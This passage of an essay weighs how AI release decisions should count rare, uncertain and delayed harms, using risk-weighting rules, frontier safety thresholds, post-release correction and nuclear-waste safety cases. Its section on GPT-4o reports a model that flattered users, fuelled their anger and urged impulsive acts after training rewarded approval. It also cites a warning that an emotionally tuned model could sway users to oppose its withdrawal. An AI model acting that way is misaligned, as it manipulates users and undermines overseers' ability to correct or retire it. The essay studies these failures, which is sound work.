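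Buchak uses a risk function, r(*p*), to say how much weight a person gives to improvements that occur with probability *p*. Someone with r(*p*) = *p* maximises expected utility. Someone cautious might have r(*p*) = *p*². To assess route B, the cautious person starts from the worst outcome, 10,000 deaths, and gives the 98% chance of avoiding it a weight of 0.98², or 96.04%. The remaining weight on the disaster is 3.96%, almost double its probability:

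- Route A: (1 − 0.999²) × 1,000 ≈ 2.
- Route B: (1 − 0.98²) × 10,000 = 396.

A person using this risk function in effect imagines running the release twice and judges it by the worse result. The expected harm from each route roughly doubles, so route B still dominates, although its harm is now 198 times that of the other route, down from 200 times.

The weighting can nonetheless change the release decision. If the diagnosis system were certain to save 300 patients, the lives saved would exceed its 201 expected deaths. But under Buchak's rule with r(*p*) = *p*², the two routes together count as 398 deaths, so the company should withhold the system.

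Zhao's argument about series is a reason to doubt this verdict. A cautious regulator who followed the rule would reject each of a thousand such systems if she judged them one at a time. If the systems were independent and she judged them as a single package, she would approve them all, because the number of disasters would be fairly predictable. The package would have a risk-weighted value of about 74,000 lives saved. It seems odd for her to reject every system in a package she would gladly accept.

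A defender of caution can answer that AI systems often don't fail independently. If a thousand hospital groups use models from the same supplier, one fault could cause a thousand failures at once, and approving more such systems wouldn't make the total harm more predictable. But this reply mainly supports caution about shared faults. It gives little reason for caution about a small system that no other system resembles.

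Other objections apply regardless of the number of releases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the concern that people who violate the independence axiom may make plans and later refuse to carry them out, and may even turn down free information. A rule that led a company to decline a free safety test would be a bad one. It is also unclear whose attitude to risk should count. Buchak's risk function describes the person making the decision, but here the patients bear the risk, and the company would have to guess how cautious they are.

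### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers would give very unlikely outcomes no weight. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton argues for rounding very small probabilities down to zero, however much is at stake. One of his reasons is a puzzle that Nicolaus Bernoulli posed in 1713. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length of game adds $1 to the expected payout, so the total is infinite. A person who cared only about expected money would pay everything she owned to play, even though she would have a 50% chance of winning only $2.

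A company that ignored every probability below 1% would ignore route A but still count route B. The 1% cut-off is only an illustration, and few philosophers would set it that high. Even so, ignoring route A is strange, because a 0.1% chance of killing 1,000 people is a serious matter in any hospital. The cut-off also requires more precision than anyone has, since the analysts' range for route B ran from 0.66% to 6.1%, which includes values on both sides of 1%.

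Worse, the company can exclude route B from its estimate by describing it in more detail. The mass failure might begin with a faulty update, a cyberattack, the supplier's bankruptcy or any of seven other causes. If each of the ten versions has a 0.2% chance, each falls below the cut-off, and the company counts zero expected deaths instead of 200, even though the danger to patients hasn't changed.

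A repair called tail discounting prevents this. The assessor ranks all the outcomes and ignores only the most extreme ones, up to a combined probability of 1%. Five of the ten versions then stay in the calculation. Oddly, route A, which was ignored before route B was added, now stays in too, because the worse outcomes of route B have already used up the 1%.

Cibinel (2023) argues that every precise version of the cut-off, including tail discounting, either still lets tiny chances of enormous payoffs dominate some decisions or produces circular preferences, in which a company prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Letting the cut-off vary with the situation doesn't help.

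Barrington (2022) raises a more practical problem in *Deontological decision theory*. Anyone who assigns a possibility zero probability must do so in every related choice, including minor ones. If the hospital company ignored route A, it would have no reason to spend even a dollar on an alarm that would catch the fault.

Cut-offs are easier to defend when they are based on limits in the evidence. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that the limits of human knowledge sometimes justify rounding very low probabilities down to zero. An assessor who estimates the probability of a strange route to disaster at one in a trillion usually can't tell it from one in a quadrillion. But this doesn't justify ignoring route A, because testers can find a fault whose probability is 0.1%, and the analysts' estimate of that probability may be quite good.

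### When tiny chances take over

Without any cut-off, an assessor can end up considering only the most far-fetched possibilities. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and *Expected Value Fanaticism* reviews proposed ways to avoid it. Suppose a critic claims that the diagnosis system has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing human extinction, and that humanity's future could otherwise contain ten thousand trillion people. The expected loss is 10,000 lives, fifty times that of route B. The reviewers would have to set aside the hospitals and discuss a scenario for which nobody has any evidence. Another critic could then produce an even larger expected loss by imagining a larger future.

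Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is difficult to avoid. If we cut the probability of route B's 2% chance of 10,000 deaths by a twentieth and multiply the deaths by ten, we get a 1.9% chance of 100,000 deaths, which is surely worse. After about 460 such steps, the probability is below one in a trillion and the number of deaths is unimaginably large. If every step made things worse, the last risk is worse than the first, so tiny chances of vast harm do outweigh much more likely but smaller harms. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either name a step where ten times as many deaths don't outweigh a slightly lower probability, or deny that "worse than" is transitive.

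The paradox mostly does not arise in safety cases, because they concern a limited number of people. About eight billion people are alive, so the sequence ends after five steps. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing all of them comes to 0.008 expected deaths, far fewer than on route A. The chance would have to be about 1 in 40 million to match route B. Engineers in other fields work with smaller probabilities than that, and reviewers could reasonably ask about a risk of that size.

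If the assessor counts everyone who might ever be born, a speculative number of future people can outweigh every other entry in the assessment. Many people think extinction is far worse than eight billion deaths because it would also prevent those future lives, and a safety case can't settle whether they are right. A sensible compromise is to report the chance of extinction separately, with the evidence for it.

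### When nobody knows the probability

All of these rules need a probability, but for some routes the analysts have only a range or nothing at all. Many people treat unknown odds as worse than known ones. In an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and most would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". In both cases they choose the bet whose odds they know. The first choice suggests that they think red is more likely than black, and the second suggests the reverse, so they can't be using one set of probabilities.

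A common rule for such cases is to judge each option by the least favourable probability in its range. Under this rule, route B's 6.1% chance counts as 610 deaths, while route A still counts as about 1 if the company has measured that route's fault rate well. A less pessimistic assessor could average the two ends of route B's range, which gives 338 deaths, or give equal weight to the best estimate of 2% and the worst case of 6.1%, which gives 405.

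Such rules give companies a reason to research uncertain harms. If the analysts could show that route B's probability was at most 3%, the worst case would fall from 610 deaths to 300. But a company that leaves out every harm it can't quantify has a reason not to do this research. Critics reply that pessimism about unknown odds has no practical justification, since the expected number of deaths is the same whether a 2% probability is known or only a best estimate.

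The most extreme rule ignores probability and compares only the worst possible outcomes. No company could release anything useful under this rule, because people can imagine a disaster following from any product. The same objection applies to withholding a product, since people can also imagine a disaster it would have prevented.

Even the milder rule can give opposite answers to the same question. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the diagnosis system would save between 100 and 700 patients over its lifetime. The company could count the deaths under each option. At worst, 611 people die if it releases the system and 700 die undiagnosed if it doesn't, so it should release. It could instead count withholding as zero and release by its net effect. The worst case is then 100 lives saved and 611 lost, a net loss of 511, so it should withhold. Decision theorists define an outcome as the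 whole resulting state of the world. This supports the first calculation, which counts the patients who die for lack of a diagnosis as well as those the system kills.

The precautionary principle raises the same issue in politics. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Even this modest version supports including the antibiotic deaths in the safety case, since uncertainty about their date and number wouldn't be enough reason to leave them out. A stronger version would forbid the release until the company had shown that no serious harm would follow.

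The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the stronger version forbids everything, because delay can cause serious harm too. In the illustrative release, the system saves five patients a year, so waiting a year would result in five deaths. If the company could use the year to cut route B's probability by more than 0.05 percentage points, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused. If it had no plan for the year, those five patients would die without any reduction in risk.

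The philosopher Stephen Gardiner has tried to defend precaution by limiting when it applies. Following John Rawls, he accepts a worst-case rule only where people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and face unacceptable outcomes under the alternatives. The diagnosis system fails the second condition, because patients care a great deal about correct diagnosis. An AI system that offered slightly better entertainment and carried an unknown chance of catastrophe would fit the conditions much better.

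The table assumes again that the diagnosis system is certain to save 300 patients, one at a time.

| Rule | Harm counted, routes A and B | Release does more good than harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 201 | Yes |
| Deaths raised to the power 1.2 | 1,266 | No |
| Buchak's rule with r(*p*) = *p*² | 398 | No |
| Ignore chances below 1% | 200 | Yes |
| The same, with route B split into ten | 0 | Yes |
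| Highest probability in the range | 611 | No |

Reviewers who want to depart from expected harm should choose their rule, and its exponent or cut-off, before they see the estimates. Otherwise they can pick whichever rule gives the answer they prefer.

### Thresholds for AI risk

Companies and regulators usually build the weighting into the level of a threshold they set in advance, and seldom calculate a weighted score for each release. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 proposal by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, distinguishes three types of threshold. A compute threshold is an amount of computing power used in training, and serves mainly to pick out models for closer scrutiny. A capability threshold, the type OpenAI uses, is a level of ability at which the company must add safeguards. A risk threshold limits the probability and severity of harm, for instance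 to a 0.1% chance of 1,000 deaths.

Koessler and her co-authors think risk thresholds are better in principle than capability thresholds, because they measure what people care about, allow the same limit for hacking as for biological weapons, and stop a company from deciding after the fact that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for a strict rule, and companies have an incentive to produce low ones. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and that risk estimates inform a release decision without determining it.

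They suggest having different assessors estimate different steps, to make the estimate harder to manipulate. The hospital company could ask an expert in medical education about step 2 of route B and a software engineer about step 4, so that neither could steer the final number. Someone would still have to check how the steps depend on one another.

The framework proposed by Koessler and her colleagues leaves several choices about weighting to whoever sets the threshold. A limit on expected deaths gives disasters no extra weight, while separate limits for different death tolls can give them as much as the regulator wants. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million a year to 1 in 100 billion a year. The threshold-setter must also decide how much margin to leave for error, and Koessler and her colleagues want more for harms that are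 severe and irreversible. A margin works much like a mild worst-case rule. If the true risk could be three times the estimate, a company that wants to stay below 0.1% has to aim for an estimate of about 0.03%.

Many industries use two risk thresholds. A risk above the higher one is unacceptable almost regardless of what it would cost to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of a further measure is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentioned a suggestion that operators near the higher threshold should spend up to ten times the benefit. On those figures, preventing route B's 200 expected deaths would be worth £330 million, and the company might have to spend up to £3.3 billion. This rule gives extra weight to high risks without treating any death as worse than another.

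AI companies have mostly adopted capability thresholds alone. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds account for whether a harm is possible but not for how likely it is. For the dangers on a company's list, a capability threshold resembles a worst-case rule, because a dangerous ability triggers safeguards even if hardly anyone would misuse it. But a danger that doesn't depend on an unusual ability, such as the medical assistant's slight tendency to overprescribe, gets no weight, as if its probability were zero.

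*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) looked for risk tolerances that state both a probability and a severity. It scored one framework, whose definition of severe harm matches OpenAI's, at 0% on this measure. The framework mentions thousands of deaths but sets no limit on their probability. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* notes that capability thresholds can still imply a risk tolerance, and recommends setting an acceptable probability for each level of severity. Those probabilities would at least show how much extra weight a company gives to large disasters.

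Ziosi and colleagues point to robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning, for decisions where probabilities are very uncertain. Analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that does tolerably well in most of them. The hospital company might find that releasing the system with an independent backup does well whether or not medical schools change their teaching, and could then choose that option without agreeing on how likely the change is. Nobody has tested the method much on frontier AI, and the result depends on which futures the analysts include.

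### Per year, per release or in total

A threshold of 0.1% means little without a stated period and activity. Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour, and nuclear regulators set them per year of reactor operation. Koessler and her co-authors suggest that twelve months might suit AI companies' business cycle, though they note that a biological weapon can take several years to develop and would then fall outside that period. They also allow a threshold to exclude second-order effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. A company might use that exclusion to leave out route B, because the deaths result indirectly from doctors' loss of skill.

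The table compares both routes with the same 0.1% limit in four ways.

| What the limit applies to | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| The first year | 0.1% | 0% |
| An average year over thirty years | 0.003% | 0.07% |
| The whole effect of one release | 0.1% | 2% |
| The whole effect of ten similar, independent releases | 1% | 18% |

Route B passes easily in the first year and also passes on a yearly average, even though its risk over the whole release is twenty times the limit. To prevent this, Koessler and her co-authors say that the limit should be stricter for shorter periods. A limit of 0.1% over thirty years is about 0.003% a year, and route B's yearly average is twenty times that. The company would have to use an average, though, because the actual risk is zero in each of the first 29 years.

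The same reasoning deals with the problem of splitting. American regulators used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so the total allowed hardly changed. If the hospital company splits route B into ten versions, it should likewise split the 0.1% allowance among them, which limits each version to a probability of 0.01%. Each version has a probability of 0.2%, so all ten exceed the limit.

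Limits per release also don't account for the number of releases. Britain has about 1,400 major industrial hazard sites. If each carried the highest risk that HSE tolerates for an accident with 50 deaths, the country could expect one such accident about every three and a half years. A public body that set a limit on the total delayed harm from medical AI would therefore need to divide that limit by the number of assistants it expected to license, and leave some of it unallocated for later releases.

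## Whether delayed harms can be corrected after release

The calculations so far assume that nobody will act on route B for thirty years. In practice, people would have that time to notice that doctors were losing their skills, and could bring back the old courses, build a backup or buy a better system. They would also know far more about medicine in year 30 than reviewers can know at release. A company could therefore argue that reviewers should concentrate on prompt harms, which allow no time to react, and leave slow harms to whoever is in charge when those harms begin to appear. OpenAI's "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion seems to rest on similar reasoning.

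Correction after release has sometimes worked. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers had been selling these gases for about forty years. In 1987 governments agreed to restrict them, industry found substitutes, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. Nobody could see or feel the damage as it happened. Governments acted because scientists had worked out how the gases caused it and knew what to measure. If reviewers leave a slow harm out of an AI release decision, there may be no analysis to show later observers what to look for.

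### Four conditions for correction

People can correct a delayed harm only if all of these are true:

1. Somebody notices the harm developing.
2. They notice before its commitment date, while people can still prevent it.
3. A remedy exists.
4. Somebody has both the power and the motive to apply it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that doctors' accuracy without the diagnosis system begins to slip in year 5. The commitment date is year 8, because by then medical schools will have let their teachers of unaided diagnosis go and hospitals will have reorganised around the system. There is a 70% chance that somebody notices in those three years. If they do, there is an 80% chance that a remedy exists and that the people in charge apply it. The chance of correction is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, so the probability of route B falls to

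2% × (1 − 0.56) = 0.88%.

Expected deaths fall from 200 to 88. If people notice only after year 8, the probability stays at 2%, however alarmed they are.

Reviewers who believe these figures should count 88 deaths rather than 200. That is still 88 times the expected harm from the prompt fault, and 0.88% is nearly nine times the example threshold of 0.1%. To bring route B below the threshold, correction would have to work 95% of the time, so detection and remedy would each have to succeed about 97.5% of the time.

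This calculation depends on the time between the first sign and the commitment date, not on the thirty-year delay. A 70% chance of noticing within three years is equivalent to about 33% a year. If the first signs came in year 7, the company would have only one year to notice them, and the risk would fall only to 1.47%. If the commitment date were year 20, somebody would almost certainly notice in time, and the risk would fall to about 0.4%. Even that figure is optimistic, because it assumes an independent chance of noticing each year, and a company that isn't looking in year 5 probably isn't looking in year 6 either.

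Analysts could also count the same correction twice. Their 2% allows for a 50% chance that medical schools keep teaching unaided diagnosis. If some schools keep teaching it because they see the danger, the 2% already includes that response. Analysts should also estimate the 70% and 80% for a world in which the early steps of route B have happened. Hospitals would have come to trust the system by then, so people may be less watchful than usual.

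The medical assistant has no single commitment date, because each year of extra prescribing creates some resistance that later measures can't undo. Suppose thirty years of use would kill 30,000 people, with each year contributing equally. A company that withdrew the assistant after eight years would still cause 8,000 deaths.

### The value of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop a natural area if nobody could later restore it. If people may soon learn more about what the area is worth, leaving it alone has extra value, because they can still develop it later. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A decision-maker who considers only average outcomes will choose the irreversible option too often, even if she is not averse to risk.

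The analysts' 2% could be an average of this kind. Suppose there is a 10% chance that medicine is fragile and a 90% chance that it is robust. Route B has a 20% chance of happening if medicine is fragile and can't happen if it is robust. The system saves ten patients a year, or 300 over thirty years. A three-year study before release would reveal whether medicine is fragile, but 30 patients whom the system could have saved would die during the study. In the table, "correction" means withdrawing the system in year 8 if medicine turns out to be fragile.

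| Choice | Calculation | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no chance of correction | 300 − 1 − 200 | 99 |
| Release now, with a 56% chance of correction | 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × (0.56 × 80 − 0.44 × 1,700) − 1 | 199 |
| Study first, and release only if medicine is robust | 0.9 × (270 − 1) | 242 |
| Release now, with correction certain | 0.9 × 300 + 0.1 × 80 − 1 | 277 |

An immediate release does more good than harm on average even if correction is impossible, but studying first saves 143 more people. If correction is certain, it is better to release the system and learn from its use. The two options break even when the chance of correction is about 80%. The practical argument for releasing first therefore holds only if the company can defend a high estimate of that chance.

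The example favours waiting because it assumes that a study can give the answer before release. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge explained why this is often impossible. The problem, now known as Collingridge's dilemma, is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Three years of laboratory tests might reveal very little about how medical schools will respond to a system that no hospital uses yet, and if the company learns nothing by waiting, 30 patients die for no benefit.

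Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to reverse. For example, the company could release the system to a tenth of hospitals for three years. About 27 of the 30 patients would then miss the benefit, but the company could watch real doctors use the system while medical schools still had strong reasons to teach the old skills. The trial would show less about how the schools would respond, because they may not change their courses until nearly every hospital has the system.

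### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice withdrawn a version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT from May 2024 to August 2025. The first withdrawal took days and the second took months.

In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

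All four conditions held for OpenAI's sycophantic GPT‑4o update. Users could see the flattery and complained about it, and nobody had come to depend on a version that was three days old. OpenAI had the earlier version ready, controlled the service by itself and had a reason to act because the update was a public embarrassment. Even so, the update reached a great many people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

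OpenAI's review before release is less reassuring. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It had no release test for sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. One training change rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes a statement in which OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use changes over time.

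The medical assistant could pass a user trial for the same reason, because patients who hope for antibiotics are pleased to get them. After release, its fault would also be much harder to spot than flattery, which can look absurd even in a single answer, because a single unnecessary prescription usually looks like ordinary medicine.

The second withdrawal began in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After users protested, OpenAI restored GPT-4o, then retired it on 13 February 2026. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, notes that OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at reducing unhealthy emotional reliance. For six months, OpenAI therefore kept offering a model it considered worse in this respect. As a partial remedy, by late September ChatGPT could switch a sensitive conversation to another model, regardless of which one the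 user had chosen.

Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI (2026) announced its retirement. Even so, more than 21,000 people signed a petition to keep it and some users cancelled their subscriptions, according to *OpenAI Retires GPT-4o and Users Are Mourning Its 'Death'* (Small, 2026). Others tried to build their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

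Users protested the removal of GPT-4o for different reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts from the protest and found that about 27% expressed attachment to the model, for instance as a companion. Other users had built their work around it. Naito's *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours after the August removal and found attachment in 78% of those in Japanese and 38% of those in English. Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which companies and regulators can still change a system. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes attachment itself a safety concern.

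These posts all come from people who cared enough to write about the change, so they can't show how common attachment was among all users. Naito's sample illustrates his claim about a closing period but doesn't measure how long that period lasts. OpenAI also cited low use and better replacements when it explained the retirement, so safety was not the only reason.

The protests only delayed the retirement. OpenAI used the extra months to make its newer models warmer and easier to customise, and most users moved to them. This fits Naito's advice to announce retirements clearly and let the old and new versions overlap. ChatGPT users could also switch to another chatbot the same day, whereas hospitals would find it much harder to give up a diagnosis system.

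OpenAI kept selling software developers access to GPT-4o after February. *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (Digital Matters, 2026) reports that this access will end on 14 January 2027, seventeen months after the first removal.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Some of GPT-4o's supporters now want OpenAI to publish the model's weights. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes an October 2026 proposal for OpenAI to release the trained model but keep its training data and methods private. OpenAI would then permanently lose the ability to roll back every copy of the model, as it did in April 2025 after an update made GPT-4o sycophantic. Roetzer pointed out this drawback of open models after that episode, in a piece from Marketing AI Institute.

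If withdrawal is the only remedy for a harm, the publication date is the commitment date. For route B, however, the developer could still publish a corrected version, and regulators could tell hospitals to stop using the faulty one, though each hospital would have to act for itself. If this reduced the chance of a successful remedy from 80% to 20%, the probability of route B would rise from 0.88% to 1.72%.

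Open weights could also make route B less likely, because hospitals with their own copies could keep working if the supplier failed and could repair the model themselves. If this halved the chance of the fifth step, in which hospitals can't repair or replace the system in time, the probability would be 0.86%, almost the same as with closed weights. Open weights have no such offsetting benefit for the medical assistant, and copies would go on overprescribing for as long as people used them.

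### How a safety case could include correction

A company that relies on correcting harms after release should have to justify that in its safety case. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how this could work for an assistant that criminals might exploit. Testers keep looking for weaknesses in the safeguards after release, and the developer uses their results to forecast the risk one month ahead. The developer also claims that it can fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month of seeing the risk rise. As long as the forecast stays below the risk threshold, the developer has time to act. The one-month period is an arbitrary placeholder for the time the developer actually needs.

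The forecast therefore has to cover at least as much time as the remedy takes. If the remedy for route B is to train new doctors, which takes ten years, the company needs a forecast that covers at least ten years.

Buhl and colleagues call a safety case a "living document". After release, the developer tracks indicators that bear on the claims in the case, and updates it at regular intervals or when some event triggers an update. For the diagnosis system, the entries might be:

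| Entry | What the company writes before release |
|---|---|
| First indicator | Accuracy of a sample of doctors working without the system, compared with the year of release |
| Second indicator | Share of medical schools that still examine students on unaided diagnosis |
| Review dates | Every year, with outside reviewers in years 3 and 6 |
| Trigger for a remedy | Accuracy falls by 1.5 points, or a quarter of schools drop the examination. The company then pays for courses, and hospitals switch the system off one day a week |
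| Trigger for withdrawal | Either indicator is still getting worse at the year 7 review |
| Who acts | A named executive, with a regulator who can order the withdrawal |

The size of the first trigger depends on the commitment date. If accuracy starts to slip in year 5 and falls by half a point a year, a trigger set at a five-point fall would not be reached until year 15, seven years too late. By year 8, accuracy will have fallen by only 1.5 points. To have a 70% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 78.5%, at the usual 5% level of significance, the company would need about 9,000 test diagnoses at release and another 9,000 in year 8. Detecting a five-point fall would take only about 900 each time. The second indicator is cheaper and would probably give an earlier warning, since schools have to change their courses before a generation of doctors can graduate without the skill.

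The company should count harms whose commitment date falls in the deployment window, as well as harms that occur in it. The safety case for year 8 would then include route B's 200 expected deaths, 22 years before they happened and while refusing to renew could still prevent them. If the analysts thought the commitment date was equally likely to fall in any year from 6 to 15, the safety case for each of those ten years would include 20 deaths. For the medical assistant, every safety case from the first year onwards would include about 1,000 deaths.

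This way of counting also has a gap. The cases for years 9 to 29 would leave out route B's deaths, because those deaths neither become committed nor occur in that period. The company would have to carry them forward from one case to the next until somebody found a new remedy or the deaths occurred.

The fourth condition, power and motive, is the hardest to guarantee in writing. The company will earn the most from keeping the system in use when hospitals depend on the system most, and it can rewrite its own triggers for withdrawal. A regulator's licence that lapsed automatically when either indicator reached its trigger would be harder to evade, provided this happened while hospitals could still manage without the system.

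### Whether present monitoring would notice

Developers already monitor their models after release, but they mostly look for abuse and for changes in the models themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that every safety case state when the developer must reassess it. Its examples are model updates, jumps in capability, changes in the scope of deployment and new intelligence about threats. But doctors could get worse at diagnosis over ten years of using the same AI system in the same hospitals without any of these happening.

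OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework has a similar weakness. Every six months OpenAI decides whether to update its risk reports on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. A diagnosis system whose capabilities stayed the same could go through sixteen of these decisions by year 8 without a new report. OpenAI also promises an update if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Doctors' loss of skill could be such a reason, but only if the original report included that risk and somebody brought OpenAI the evidence.

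OpenAI's monitoring after launch uses automated detection, human review and investigations. These methods could easily reveal how often an AI medical assistant recommends antibiotics, because every recommendation passes through the company's servers, but they can't reveal how well doctors diagnose without the assistant. Hospital laboratories hold the data on antibiotic resistance, and medical schools hold the information on what they teach. OpenAI's incident process accepts notifications from regulators and the press, which is probably how the company would learn of rising resistance or declining diagnostic skill. But a decline in skill of half a point a year may never produce anything people recognise as an incident.

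A shared record would help oversight bodies notice delayed harms. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* proposes linking safety claims to live measurements and keeping verified cases in a registry, where oversight bodies could compare systems and trace changes. If the registry included prescribing rates, they could see whether the rates of ten AI medical assistants were all drifting in the same direction.

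Researchers would also need to know which version of a model people were using. Naito limited his study to 48 hours because OpenAI kept changing GPT-5 without documenting the changes, so he couldn't have told whether later reactions differed because users had changed or because the model had. Researchers tracing a decline in doctors' skills over thirty years would have the same problem, unless the developer published a dated record of every version.

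## How nuclear waste and environmental permits handle distant harm

A safety case for a nuclear waste repository has to cover the time after the operator has gone. Workers spend decades filling the tunnels, then seal them and leave, but the waste stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. If an AI company's safety cases cover only the years in which it runs a system, they leave out the equivalent period. Planning authorities face a smaller version of this problem when they approve an oil well, because most of the climate damage comes later, when other people burn the oil. In both fields, regulators and courts have had to decide how much of the later harm to take into account.

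### Safety after closure

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Experiences in Safety Cases for Geological Repositories (INTESC)* reports that waste programmes worldwide have adopted safety cases. In these, the programmes have to argue that a repository will stay safe "beyond the time when active control of the facility can be ensured".

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Nature and Purpose of the Post-closure Safety Cases for Geological Repositories* (2013) explains how developers build such an argument. In outline:

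1. They describe the waste, the rock and the engineered barriers, and what each barrier is for.
2. They list the features, events and processes that could affect the barriers, such as corrosion, earthquakes and ice ages, and combine these into scenarios.
3. For each scenario, they calculate how much radioactive material escapes, how it reaches people, and what dose someone living nearby would receive.
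4. They compare the dose with a legal limit, and add evidence that doesn't depend on the calculation, such as natural deposits that have stayed in place for a very long time.
5. They state which uncertainties remain and how they plan to deal with them, so that a regulator can decide whether the project should go on to its next stage.

The barriers have to work in different ways, so that one can make up for the failure of another. *Development of a generic safety narrative for a UK geological disposal facility* gives the example of a layer of clay around the waste containers. The clay protects the containers and slows the escape of radioactive material if one fails.

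Developers of nuclear waste repositories can't rely on anyone looking after the site. The Nuclear Energy Agency allows monitoring after closure but doesn't let the safety case depend on it, because later societies may lose the interest or ability to continue. The safety case can count on archives and warning markers for a few centuries at most. An AI company that expects somebody to correct a slow harm is relying on the kind of future care that repository developers have to leave out of their safety cases.

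The hardest scenario to assess is people accidentally drilling into the repository long after everyone has forgotten it. Nobody can estimate how likely this is, because it depends on future technology and society. Regulators therefore usually prescribe a simplified accident, and the developer calculates its consequences without guessing its probability.

Dose calculations also mean less the further ahead they go. The waste itself becomes less hazardous, though the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Considering Timescales in the Post-closure Safety of Geological Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (2009) notes that some hazard remains for extremely long periods. But after a few generations, people's habits and health may have changed so much that a given dose no longer corresponds to a known number of cancers. Regulators then use the calculated dose mainly to compare designs, and give more weight to other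 evidence, such as the stability of the rock. Under a French rule from 1991, for example, a limit of 25 millirem a year decides whether a repository is acceptable for at least the first 10,000 years, and after that the same figure is only a reference value. (A millirem is a unit of radiation dose. Americans receive about 300 a year from natural sources, on one widely cited estimate.)

### The Yucca Mountain dispute

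In 1987 the United States Congress chose Yucca Mountain, in Nevada, as the only site the government could study for its most dangerous nuclear waste. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write safety standards for the site "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences.

In 1995, the US National Academy of Sciences found no scientific basis for limiting the safety standard for the proposed Yucca Mountain nuclear waste repository to 10,000 years. It judged that scientists could assess most of the repository's physical and geological behaviour for about a million years, and that the greatest risk to people might not come for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. It recommended applying the standard at the time of greatest risk, provided that this fell within the period when the geology remained stable.

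The EPA's 2001 rule nevertheless set a dose limit for only the first 10,000 years: 15 millirem a year to a hypothetical local resident. The Energy Department, which would run the repository, had to calculate and publish the highest later dose, but the rule didn't limit it. The EPA argued that projections over longer periods were too unreliable for a licensing decision, that it used 10,000 years for other hazardous waste, and that many other countries did the same. It also thought a shorter period would make engineers concentrate on features they could control, such as the containers.

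Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period because the EPA had rejected the Academy's advice, which Congress had told it to follow. The judges did not decide whether 10,000 years would have been unreasonable without that instruction. They added that it "might be a very different case" if the EPA had started from the Academy's recommendation and then adjusted it for policy reasons. The ruling therefore doesn't establish that regulators must always look as far ahead as the worst harm.

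The Academy's reasoning is more useful for AI than the court's. The Academy quoted an earlier scientific panel's complaint that a 10,000-year limit "makes compliance rather easy", since the worst doses would probably come later. An AI safety case that covers only one year has the same defect if the system's worst harm comes in year 30.

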